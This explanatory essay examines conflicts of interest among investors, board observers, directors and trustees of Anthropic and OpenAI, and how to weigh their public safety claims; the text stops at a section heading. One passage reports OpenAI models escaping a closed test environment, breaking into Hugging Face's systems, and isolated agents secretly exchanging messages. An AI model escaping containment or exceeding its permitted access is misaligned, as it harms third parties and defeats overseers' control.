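# Conflicts of interest among investors and board observers in frontier AI companies, and how to weigh what they say about safety

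## Investors, directors and observers: who they are and what they owe the company

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of the first investors in the AI company Anthropic and a non-voting observer on its board. In November 2026, as Anthropic went public, he told The New York Times that "A.I. is moving too fast" and that every company at the frontier should slow down. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces his statement. Several facts affect how much weight an outsider should give it, and they point in different directions. Moskovitz had access to Anthropic's boardroom, which few critics of AI companies ever get. He had also invested in the company, and board observers usually promise to keep what they hear confidential.

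The question of how to weigh a conflict of interest comes up whenever someone with a tie to a frontier AI company makes a public claim about safety. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models. A safety claim may be about how dangerous a company's models are, how good its safeguards are, or whether it keeps its safety commitments. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies have to publish so little. The public therefore relies mostly on people who have been inside the company, nearly all of whom have some tie to it.

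### Five roles

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that in an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, and the board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Board observers and holders of information rights have contractual rights instead of votes. Anthropic has added trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its board.

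| Role | Can decide | Learns | Owes a duty to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholder | Who sits on the board, if the shares carry votes | What the company publishes | Normally nobody |
| Director | All board business, by vote | Board papers and management's answers | The company and its stockholders |
| Board observer | Nothing | Board papers and discussion, within the contract's limits | The company, as far as the contract goes |
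| Holder of information rights | Nothing | The reports listed in the contract, mostly financial | The company, as far as the contract goes |
| Trustee (Anthropic) | Who holds a majority of board seats | Advance notice of certain board actions, and whatever leaders share when seeking advice | The trust's purpose |

A stockholder owns part of the company and gains when its value rises, but does not necessarily have a vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's share of Anthropic's stock at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, and neither can vote on general matters. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both chartered, stockholders may generally vote and speak in their own interest. Among stockholders, only those who control a company take on a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of others.

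Every director has that duty, including directors appointed by investors, as is common in start-ups. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes board seats as a concrete way for investors to reduce their risk, since the board hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets and decides whether to sell the company. Many companies also pay directors in shares, so that directors gain when stockholders gain. Corporate lawyers consider this a safeguard, but it is also a reason for some caution about what directors say on whether a model is dangerous.

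A board observer hears much of what a director hears but cannot vote. The seat by itself does not normally bring a fiduciary duty, and a contract sets its terms. People in very different positions can be observers, so the title alone is not enough to judge their interests or duties. Moskovitz was an investor. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano observe the board of OpenAI's commercial company and are also directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls it. As directors, they owe fiduciary duties to the foundation and its mission.

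Holders of information rights don't attend board meetings. They receive reports, typically on revenue, cash and budgets, which contain little about how a model behaved in testing. Strategic investors, meaning investors that are also suppliers, customers or competitors, also learn about the company through their own dealings with it. Seven of them bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside the public offering, and by Zinner's account five of the seven already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. A chip firm can see how fast its customer is ordering, which helps it guess how soon the next model will arrive but is much less useful for guessing whether the model will be safe.

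The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) hold a special class of stock with no economic value and advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially on AI's risks, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The stock also entitles them to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Their task is to see that Anthropic balances profit against public benefit responsibly. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, which leaves their independence open to dispute.

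Founders and senior staff know the most about a frontier company, and they usually own a good deal of it. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, says that overseers with no money at stake may be less conflicted than insiders but start with less information, which can make them worse judges of a technical risk. If that is right, a listener who trusts only people without shares will often be listening to people who know less.

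### How OpenAI and Anthropic are built

The companies are structured differently, but each is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation oversees OpenAI's commercial company and holds 26 percent of its equity. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Foundation directors owe their duties to the foundation, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's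 board, so the foundation's board oversees a company board with largely the same members.

The main exception is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the foundation's board. It can require the company to change its safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors receive on safety. Day to day, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

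Anthropic has no parent. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026, and it has split votes from money by issuing several classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes. The trust's Class T stock elects a majority of the board, at present four of seven directors. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, enough to fill the other three seats. Members of the public buy Class A shares and divide the remaining 49.9 percent. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N, which has no vote. (The label invites confusion, because OpenAI also has a Class N stock. There it belongs to the foundation, and it is the stock that carries the power to appoint directors.)

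Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's first public filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust's majority. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

An investor without a vote may still have influence over a company, and may still have a reason to protect its standing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and others who hold large stakes in a company's future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace. Its main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff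 and from Microsoft, an investor that also supplied the company. Stockholders did not vote on either decision.

### What a conflict of interest is, and what it is not

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (New England Journal of Medicine), defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence "professional judgment concerning a primary interest". The primary interest is what the person's professional duties require them to serve. Thompson's examples, quoted in Spevick (2003), *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, are a patient's welfare and the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, such as money.

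The phrase "set of conditions" matters because it makes a conflict of interest a fact about a person's situation. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, by a National Academies committee on medical ethics, keeps Thompson's distinction and concludes from it that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually sways anyone. Saying that a doctor has a financial conflict therefore doesn't accuse the doctor of letting money affect prescriptions.

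The committee gives a practical reason for not looking at the person's motives or the quality of the decision instead. Outsiders can seldom establish motives, and people competent to judge a decision on its merits may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Both difficulties are worse with frontier AI, because a newspaper reader can neither inspect an investor's motives nor rerun the tests on an unreleased model.

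Secondary interests are mostly legitimate, and money is not the most corrupting of them. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or loyalty. A critic who owns no shares may still work for a competitor or have built a reputation on predicting disaster.

Thompson was writing about professionals, so applying this account to investors takes a further step. An investor's role doesn't come with a primary interest, as a doctor's does. Making money is the ordinary point of investing, and an investor who pursues it quietly has no conflict in this sense. The conflict arguably begins when the investor speaks to the public about safety and the public relies on the statement being accurate. Accuracy is then the primary interest, and the shares are the secondary one.

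The law defines directors' primary interest differently at the two companies. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance those financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and against its public benefit purpose. An OpenAI director who considers investors' returns when deciding whether a model is safe to release is therefore breaking a rule, while an Anthropic director who does so is, within limits, doing the job. The Anthropic director's conflict, if there is one, comes from shares the director personally owns.

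Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies committee would ask how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship has been, how much latitude the person has, how much harm a skewed judgement could do, and whether anyone holds the person to account. By those tests, a founder with billions in stock who describes unpublished results that nobody else can check has a very severe conflict, while someone with a few hundred dollars of shares who repeats a published result has a trivial one.

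Showing that a speaker has a conflict of interest does not show that they are biased or acting in bad faith, though people often confuse the three. Bias is an actual lean in someone's judgement, which they may not be aware of. An investor with a conflict can still judge fairly, and an academic with no financial stake in the industry can be badly biased. Bad faith, which is worse and rarer, means saying something one does not believe or hiding something in order to mislead.

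The third is a duty of confidentiality, which does not depend on having a stake. It can create what the committee calls a "conflict of obligation", a clash between two duties that both have a claim to come first. The committee's example is a doctor who must keep a patient's infection secret but also wants to stop the patient from harming someone else. A trustee with no shares who learned in confidence that a safeguard had failed would be in much the same position. Outsiders could not tell the trustee's silence from that of a stockholder protecting the share price. A stockholder who sold their shares would no longer have that financial interest but would still be bound by any promise of secrecy.

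### Four kinds of safety claim

A speaker's position matters more for some claims than for others. Public claims about AI safety fall roughly into four kinds: factual claims about a model's tests, claims that a company kept a commitment, forecasts of danger, and judgements of a company's character.

Inside knowledge is most valuable when it concerns facts about tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, says that a team at the company had noticed supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages as early as May but did not understand what this meant. In June, someone on that team could have told the public something true and important that no outsider could have known.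 Outsiders can check such a claim only once the company publishes, a victim comes forward or an independent evaluator gets access. But attending board meetings doesn't give someone the knowledge that laboratory staff have. The campaign group could not establish whether even the SSC, the company's safety committee, had heard about the earlier failures, and it would be rash to assume that an ordinary board observer knows more than that committee does.

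Outsiders can check whether a company kept some of its promises, but for others they have to rely on the people involved. OpenAI agreed that within a year of its October 2025 restructuring, a second foundation director, in addition to Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Anyone could check this by comparing the membership of the two boards. Not For Private Gain did so in September 2026 and found the promise still unmet; Christiano joined the foundation's board that same month. OpenAI also promised that its directors would consider only the mission when making decisions about safety. Only people who were present know what the directors considered, and most of them are directors themselves, with an interest in the answer.

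Insiders have less of an advantage when it comes to forecasts of danger, such as Moskovitz's warning that AI is moving too fast. An insider may know what an unreleased model can do or how soon the next one is due, and both matter. But a forecast also depends on what competitors and governments will do and how hard the remaining technical problems turn out to be, and nobody can learn that from one company's board papers. Outsiders can examine the argument immediately, but they have to wait to see whether the prediction comes true.

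Judgements of character, such as that the leaders are honest or that the company takes safety seriously, draw on long acquaintance and are the hardest for outsiders to check. Insiders can also disagree about them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen report that within days nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had signed a letter calling the board incompetent to oversee OpenAI. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, and Stokel-Walker reports that exactly what happened is still disputed three years later.

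A single statement can contain more than one kind of claim. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. A court or an attorney general could check the number of requests against the committee's papers. Whether the company pushed back is closer to a judgement, and the public has to rely on Kolter's account of it.

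## How a financial stake can bias what an investor says about safety

A financial stake in a company can affect what an investor says in public, even if nobody gives an order or tells a lie. The investor may choose a milder word, put off an interview, or slightly overestimate the strength of reassuring evidence. The largest outside owners of Anthropic and OpenAI also have interests beyond the share price, because they sell the companies computing power, compete with them or act as their landlords. Some of these interests give investors a reason to reassure the public, some a reason to alarm it, and several a reason to say nothing.

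### Who owns Anthropic and OpenAI

Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that, at the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's 14.6 percent of Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 percent about $147 billion. Both hold only non-voting Class N stock. The percentages exclude extra shares that the underwriting banks took up, which dilute both holders slightly. Amazon also owns notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Exchanging all of them would give it 23.6 percent, but the terms cap how many it can exchange.

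The seven companies in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Anthropic (2026) announced that they had bought 313 million Class N shares at the same price as the public.

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the figures for its owners are less certain. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent, one point more than the OpenAI Foundation's. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has paid $64.6 billion for roughly 13 percent, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* The only figure for Nvidia, 3.47 percent, comes from a leaked table reported in LongPort's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure*. The VC Corner notes that the table is labelled "estimated/reconstructed". The table gives SoftBank 11.75 percent rather than roughly 13, so its Nvidia figure could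 be off by a similar margin. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in a funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. At that valuation, the full $50 billion would buy a little under 6 percent.

| Company | Holder | Share of the company | Appoints directors? | Other ties |
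|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | No | Sells it computing, resells its models, competes with it |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | No | Sells it computing, resells its models, competes with it |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 27% | No | Sells it computing |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Yes | Oversees it |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% | No | Backs data centres that it leases |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 3.5% (leaked estimate) | No | Sells it chips |
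| OpenAI | Amazon | Under 6% if it pays in full | No | Has a commercial partnership with it |

Most of these holders cannot choose a director, but that does not change what they stand to gain or lose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Class N stock the same rights as the public's Class A stock except on voting and conversion. When a strategic partner sells a Class N share to an unrelated buyer, the share generally converts to Class A, so the lack of a vote should lower its price very little. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, and its stake kept its value. If OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, Microsoft would lose slightly more than the foundation that appoints the board.

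Public statements may matter more to an investor who has no vote. An investor who dislikes a decision but cannot vote directors out can still enforce a contract, sell, complain in private or talk to the press.

The OpenAI Foundation's own financial interest is easy to overlook because it is a charity. Its holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* said that a higher valuation expands the foundation's capacity to fund philanthropy. That is true, so the body responsible for stopping an unsafe release has more to give away when the company's valuation rises. Its directors must ignore this when they decide about safety, but that rule doesn't remove the interest.

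### From money to speech

Shareholders gain when the price rises, and people will usually pay more for a company whose models they believe to be safe, so investors who own shares have a reason to be reassuring about safety. Investors who are about to buy shares have the opposite incentive. The seven companies in Anthropic's private sale had promised a fixed sum in dollars before anyone knew the price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculates that they received 38 million fewer shares at $83 a share than they would have at $74, the middle of the expected range. Amazon's notes were worth a fixed number of shares, so the same difference added about $16.6 billion to their value. For a few days in November, bad news about Anthropic would have got the seven buyers more shares for their money and cost Amazon billions. Google was both a buyer and an existing shareholder,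 and its existing holding was many times larger than its purchase.

Alarming statements about a model can also push up the price of a company's shares. A company that calls its new model too dangerous to release is telling investors that the model is very capable, and some will take that as good news. A warning about what a model can do is therefore weaker evidence that the speaker is impartial than a warning about how badly the company controls it.

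Existing shareholders have more to lose from bad news before a funding round closes, because new investors will see it before they agree on a price. In September, OpenAI outlined a plan to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reports that investors showed less interest than OpenAI had expected, so it cut the plan to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and moved its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported in early November that part of the money had come in. A shareholder who publicly doubted OpenAI's safeguards this winter could jeopardize the rest of the round, so shareholders have an incentive to offer reassurance, or at least to wait until the round closes before raising doubts. Anthropic's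 shareholders have less to fear from this, since by Zinner's account the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its offering and private sale.

Debt gives an investor more reason to fear a drop in a company's value. SoftBank has borrowed $10 billion on terms tied to the value of its OpenAI shares. Singh explains that the lenders hold cash as security and have no claim on the shares themselves, but if the shares lose enough value, SoftBank can be required to put up more cash or repay the loan early. An investor without debts could wait out the same drop.

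Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young companies, and they need founders to invite them into deals. This gives them a reason to avoid criticising AI companies in public. Fan and Nguyen describe a market in which the fear of missing out on AI has grown to "irrational proportions" and funds herd behind a few leading firms. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms were in line to make at least ten times their investment in Anthropic. A firm that publicly criticises one laboratory earns nothing for doing so and may lose its place in another laboratory's next round.

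Access to information can bias an investor in much the same way. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its arrangements with cloud companies give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that they may learn things useful for their own competing products. A cloud company that quarrelled publicly with Anthropic would risk losing some of that access.

Silence is the hardest of these effects to detect, because there is no statement to examine. If cautious investors keep quiet because they want to be invited into future deals, the public hears mainly from enthusiasts and from people too rich or too detached to need the next deal, and may assume that they represent investors in general.

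Reputation can favour any of the three. Investors raise money on their record of judging companies, so someone who praised a laboratory early will be slow to admit that its safety work has deteriorated. Someone known for warning about AI has a similar reason to keep warning. But reputation is also the only interest here that can reward being right, especially when others will soon find out, as with a claim about a test that the company is going to publish. When an investor makes a forecast about the 2040s, their reputation is likely to depend more on staying consistent or agreeing with people they respect.

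### Suppliers that own shares

A chip or cloud company that invests in an AI company it supplies gains twice from that company's growth, through sales and through the value of its shares. The AI company spends the invested cash, and usually much more, on chips or computing capacity from the supplier, which books the sale as revenue. The AI company uses the capacity to train larger models and serve more customers, and if the customers come, the supplier's stake in the AI company is worth more.

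*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of its total revenue. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Google and Amazon also keep a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Lichtenberg reports that sales through these services and Microsoft's made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

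Anthropic owes Google and Amazon the committed sums whether or not it uses the capacity. A report that one model behaved badly in a test might lower the share price, but it would not reduce those payments unless Anthropic became unable to make them. A general slowdown in building larger models, however, would threaten later orders. Statements by an investor that is also a supplier are therefore likely to be least reliable on whether the industry should slow down, and somewhat more reliable on whether a particular model is flawed.

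Some suppliers have also tied their investments to targets. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. It paid $2.5 billion in the private sale, and the rest depends on further deliveries. Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that $10 billion came at once and $30 billion depended on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts let Google tie that $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue. Google's purchase in the private sale counted towards its commitment, and $10 billion remained afterwards, according to Zinner.

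Broadcom has the most complicated arrangement. It supplies equipment to Anthropic, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in the private sale, and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on its chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Broadcom is thus Anthropic's lessor, lender and shareholder, and in all three roles it needs Anthropic to keep growing fast enough to pay.

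Revenue targets like these affect the AI company's managers more directly than the supplier. If Anthropic delayed a release for safety reasons and missed a target, Google would keep its money for longer, while Anthropic would have to find the money elsewhere. The targets are therefore a direct reason to be more careful with what Anthropic's executives say about the cost of delay, but only an indirect reason to be more careful with what Google's executives say about it. Outsiders can't tell how strong the effect is, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the contracts it filed.

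As Zinner points out, the existence of such rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, has called the conflicts deep. Anthropic and Khan were both talking mainly about competition, so a further inference is needed to conclude that the conflicts bias statements about safety.

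### Stakes in rivals

An investor who owns part of a competitor may gain from criticising a laboratory. *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) describes the holdings of three directors of large technology companies who were in a similar position in 2023. Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board that March, was a director of Microsoft and a co-founder of Inflection AI, whose assistant competed with Microsoft's. Marc Andreessen was a director of Meta, and his venture firm had joined funding rounds for OpenAI, Mistral and Character AI, which all competed with Meta in AI. John Doerr was a director of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chaired Kleiner Perkins, a venture firm with a stake in Together AI, which competed with Google's cloud business. Doerr's case was the mildest because he had stepped back from new investments more than seven years earlier.

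Meyer reported that the holdings broke no law. The companies also did not have to mention them in the statements they send to stockholders before a vote, because American rules require a company to disclose large transactions with a director's other businesses, but not whether those businesses compete with it. Meta disclosed Andreessen's interest in a virtual-reality fitness firm it had bought, but did not have to disclose his interest in OpenAI. A reader who relied on these filings would have missed the interest that mattered most for judging what Andreessen said about AI.

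Specialists in corporate governance disagreed about how serious this was. Nell Minow and Charles Elson thought the directors should leave one of the two companies. Minow argued that leaving the room for certain votes would not help much, because AI affects every part of a technology company's strategy. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, answered that boards often invite such people because they know the whole field, and that the region has grown rich by letting knowledge spread between companies. They were arguing about loyalty and confidential information, and none of them accused the three men of slanting what they said about safety.

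It is also hard to say which way Hoffman's and Andreessen's financial interests would have slanted what they said about safety. Hoffman stood to gain through Inflection if customers came to distrust OpenAI's models, but he also sat on the board of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in those models. Andreessen's firm had money in several competing labs, so it would gain little if the public shifted its trust from one to another, and it stood to lose if the public or a legislature turned against AI in general.

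Far larger holdings of this kind exist today. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each have money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic while selling Gemini models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. If a Google executive raised doubts about Claude's safety and Anthropic's share price fell 5 percent as a result, Google's holding would lose a little over $7 billion. Google would gain overall only if Gemini won more than that in new business and none of the doubt spread to Gemini.

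When an investor criticises a laboratory, it helps to check whether the criticism would also harm companies the investor owns. A rival's owner can profit from saying "This company broke its promise to test the model", which harms only that company, but "Nobody knows how to control models like these" harms the rival too. The narrow accusation may well be true, and rivals often have the skill and the motive to find a real fault.

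### What a warning costs

A hypothetical investor owns 1 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, a stake of $10 billion. The investor learns of a serious weakness in the company's safeguards and considers telling the public. If the warning cuts the company's value by 5 percent, the investor loses $500 million.

If the investor reassures the public instead, the truth may come out later, along with the fact that the investor knew it. Suppose the investor's reputation brings in $30 million a year through fees and better deals, exposure would end this income for ten years, and the chance of exposure is one in three. Exposure would then cost $300 million, so the expected loss is $100 million, a fifth of the cost of speaking up. For an investor with the same reputation but a stake of only 0.01 percent, the warning costs $5 million, while the false reassurance still has an expected cost of $100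 million. The two costs are equal at a stake of 0.2 percent, or $2 billion.

On these assumptions, reputation restrains small holders but does little to restrain very large ones. The assumed 5 percent drop is the weak point, because a long-term owner may hardly notice it. The Information reported that Anthropic's shares closed up 17 percent on their first day, and Zinner's closing price of $88.91 for the next day implies a fall of about 8 percent. And if the weakness would become public within a few months anyway, an early warning only makes the loss come sooner.

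Owners also have a financial reason to want the weakness fixed. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that halves the company's value, and a warning cuts that chance to 5 percent. The lower risk is worth $250 million to the 1 percent holder, half of what the public warning costs. But telling the chief executive privately might get the weakness fixed without lowering the share price. If this investor cared only about money, they would therefore warn the company and say nothing publicly. The calculation also leaves out the harm to outsiders, which could be far greater than the harm to stockholders in an accident with a frontier model.

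### "They own shares, so discount them"

The commonest response to an investor's statement about safety runs four claims together. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The speaker owns shares worth enough to matter to them.
2. Those shares would gain if people believed the statement.
3. This prospect affected what the speaker said.
4. A statement affected in this way is weaker evidence.

Share ownership is usually the easiest part to establish, but its importance depends on the rest of a person's finances. A $10 million stake may be most of an employee's wealth but a negligible part of a billionaire's. Owning no shares is also weak evidence that a person is unbiased. The leaked table of OpenAI's owners lists "None/Pending" beside Sam Altman's name. If that is right, checking only for share ownership would flag an engineer with a modest stock grant but miss Altman, who has perhaps the strongest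 interest in OpenAI's success.

Saying "our safeguards work" would raise the value of a shareholder's stake, while saying "our safeguards failed" would probably lower it. The argument for discounting what a shareholder says therefore does not apply to one such as Moskovitz who says that AI is moving too fast, unless that person has another interest that favours alarm, such as a stake in a rival or a reputation for warnings.

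A conflict of interest does not establish that money affected what an investor said, though people often assume it did. Investors tend to buy what they already believe in. Someone who thinks that Anthropic is the most careful laboratory may invest for that reason and later repeat the opinion. It is therefore worth checking what the person said before investing. If they already held the view, the stake did not create it, although it may since have made the view harder to give up.

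Even when money has influenced a statement, the statement loses value only to the extent that the listener relies on the speaker's judgement. If an investor would have called the company safe regardless of the facts, the statement gives the listener no reason to think the company is either safer or less safe than they thought before. A published test that others can repeat is equally good evidence whether an investor or someone else cites it.

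## What a board observer sees and what can be withheld

When outsiders cannot repeat a test, they have to ask how much of it the speaker has seen. Board observers may see a lot because they attend the meetings where a company's managers answer to its directors, but their access depends on a contract that usually lets the company ask them to leave.

Observers are common in private companies and very rare in public ones. *The Board Observer* (Gasaway and Winter, 2025), a memorandum by two partners at the law firm Skadden, cites a survey in which 82 percent of venture capital funds said they used observers. Founders have become more reluctant to give up board seats, and funding rounds have grown. The lead investor may get a director, while the others usually get an observer or a quarterly update.

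### The observer clause

American start-ups and their investors commonly work from the NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), a template from the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for venture capital funds. The template's observer clause lets a named investor send a representative to board meetings as long as the investor holds an agreed number of shares.

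The clause requires the company to give the observer copies of all notices, minutes and other materials that it gives the directors. If the directors received only a one-page summary of a safety test, the clause gives the observer no right to the full results. An optional phrase requires the company to send the observer's copies "promptly" after the directors get theirs. A contract without that phrase sets no deadline, so an observer might first read a document after the directors have voted on it.

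The template lets the representative attend every board meeting but does not mention committees, which Gasaway and Winter report that observer contracts typically cover. Committee access could matter a great deal for safety. If a company hands its safety work to a committee, as OpenAI's foundation has done with the SSC, someone who observes only the full board hears just what the committee reports back.

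In return, the representative must agree to keep all of this information confidential. A separate clause forbids the investor to use confidential information for anything except monitoring the investment or making decisions about it. The clause therefore doesn't allow the investor to use the information to warn the public, although disclosure law limits what such a promise can prevent.

The company also has the right to withhold papers and exclude the observer from all or part of a meeting. The template lists the grounds for doing so, and each could cover something relevant to safety.

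| Ground for withholding or exclusion | Example of a safety matter it could cover |
|---|---|
| Access would probably damage the company's legal privilege | A lawyer's advice after a model breaks into another company's systems |
| Access would probably disclose trade secrets or highly confidential information | Test results that reveal how the company trained a model |
| Access would probably harm the company competitively | The planned release date of a model still in testing |
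| The discussion is solely about something in which the observer or investor may have a conflict of interest | A proposal to slow down orders from the chip firm that sent the observer |
| The observer or investor is a competitor (optional) | Anything |

"Highly confidential" is probably the broadest of these terms, since a frontier AI company could describe almost any unpublished test result that way. The company makes the first judgement about whether a ground applies, and the clause does not require it to tell the observer what it has held back. Observers may therefore not realise that papers have been withheld, although they will know they are missing something if they have to leave the room.

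Legal privilege, which protects confidential advice between a company and its lawyers, is the most common limit on what an observer sees. Delaware law treats directors as joint clients with the company, so they share the privilege. Observers do not, and a company that shows them legal advice usually can no longer keep it from an opponent in court. After a serious accident with a model, a company is likely to call in its lawyers early, so an observer could lose access to the discussion when it matters most for safety.

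Whether the ground for competitors applies depends on the investor. The template exempts an investment fund that owns less than 20 percent of a competitor and cannot appoint a director there. The NVCA notes that large funds expect the contract to exempt them explicitly, and advises caution about strategic investors. A venture fund with 15 percent of one laboratory could therefore observe the board of another, but a cloud company that builds its own models could not, even though it is far more likely to have engineers who could judge technical claims about safety.

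Investors have few other ways to get a withheld document. The template allows larger investors to visit the company, examine its books and question its officers, but the company may refuse to share trade secrets or confidential information and does not have to create new material. Until the company goes public, investors also give up their right under Delaware law to inspect its books and records.

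Under the template, observer rights end immediately before a company completes its initial public offering, because a listed company can tell investors only what it files publicly. On those terms, an observer such as Moskovitz would have lost his seat as Anthropic went public. The provision that ends the observer's access does not mention the promise of confidentiality, so a former observer may still have to keep what he learned secret. Anthropic and its investors could have agreed on different terms. Investors sometimes get observer rights through a side letter, a separate agreement with the company, so a company may have had observers even if the main investors' rights agreement it files contains no observer clause.

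### Why an observer usually owes no fiduciary duty

Directors owe fiduciary duties because they manage the company, whereas observers have no management role and usually attend on behalf of an investor. Older versions of the NVCA's template nevertheless called for observers to act in a "fiduciary manner" with the information they received. Gasaway and Winter report that the association removed those words in 2020.

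A Delaware director has a duty of oversight and might breach it by ignoring clear signs that a model was dangerous. An observer does not have that duty, and could notice the same signs, say nothing in the meeting and report them to the investor.

The rule has exceptions. Packin and Alon-Beck (2026) write in *The Impact Observer* that whether an observer is a fiduciary depends on the facts. British law recognises "shadow directors", outsiders whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, and Delaware imposes duties on a stockholder who actually controls a company or its board. A single observer who asks questions and makes suggestions would have far less influence than either.

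Packin and Alon-Beck see the lack of liability as an advantage, arguing that someone who cannot vote and carries little legal risk can be more candid than a director. They propose an "impact observer" who would warn the board when a company drifts away from its mission. Their evidence is thin, because it comes from a survey of about a dozen lawyers and investment professionals who were predicting how the role would work, not reporting how observers have performed. Most expected such an observer to notice problems with the mission sooner than the directors would, and a few feared "green window-dressing".

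The argument also assumes that directors talk as freely with an observer present as they would alone. In *Board Observers*, a study of start-ups, Packin and Alon-Beck (2025) considered whether observers have a chilling effect on directors. If they do, an observer learns less from a meeting than a director would have learned had the observer been absent.

### How carefully an observer must check

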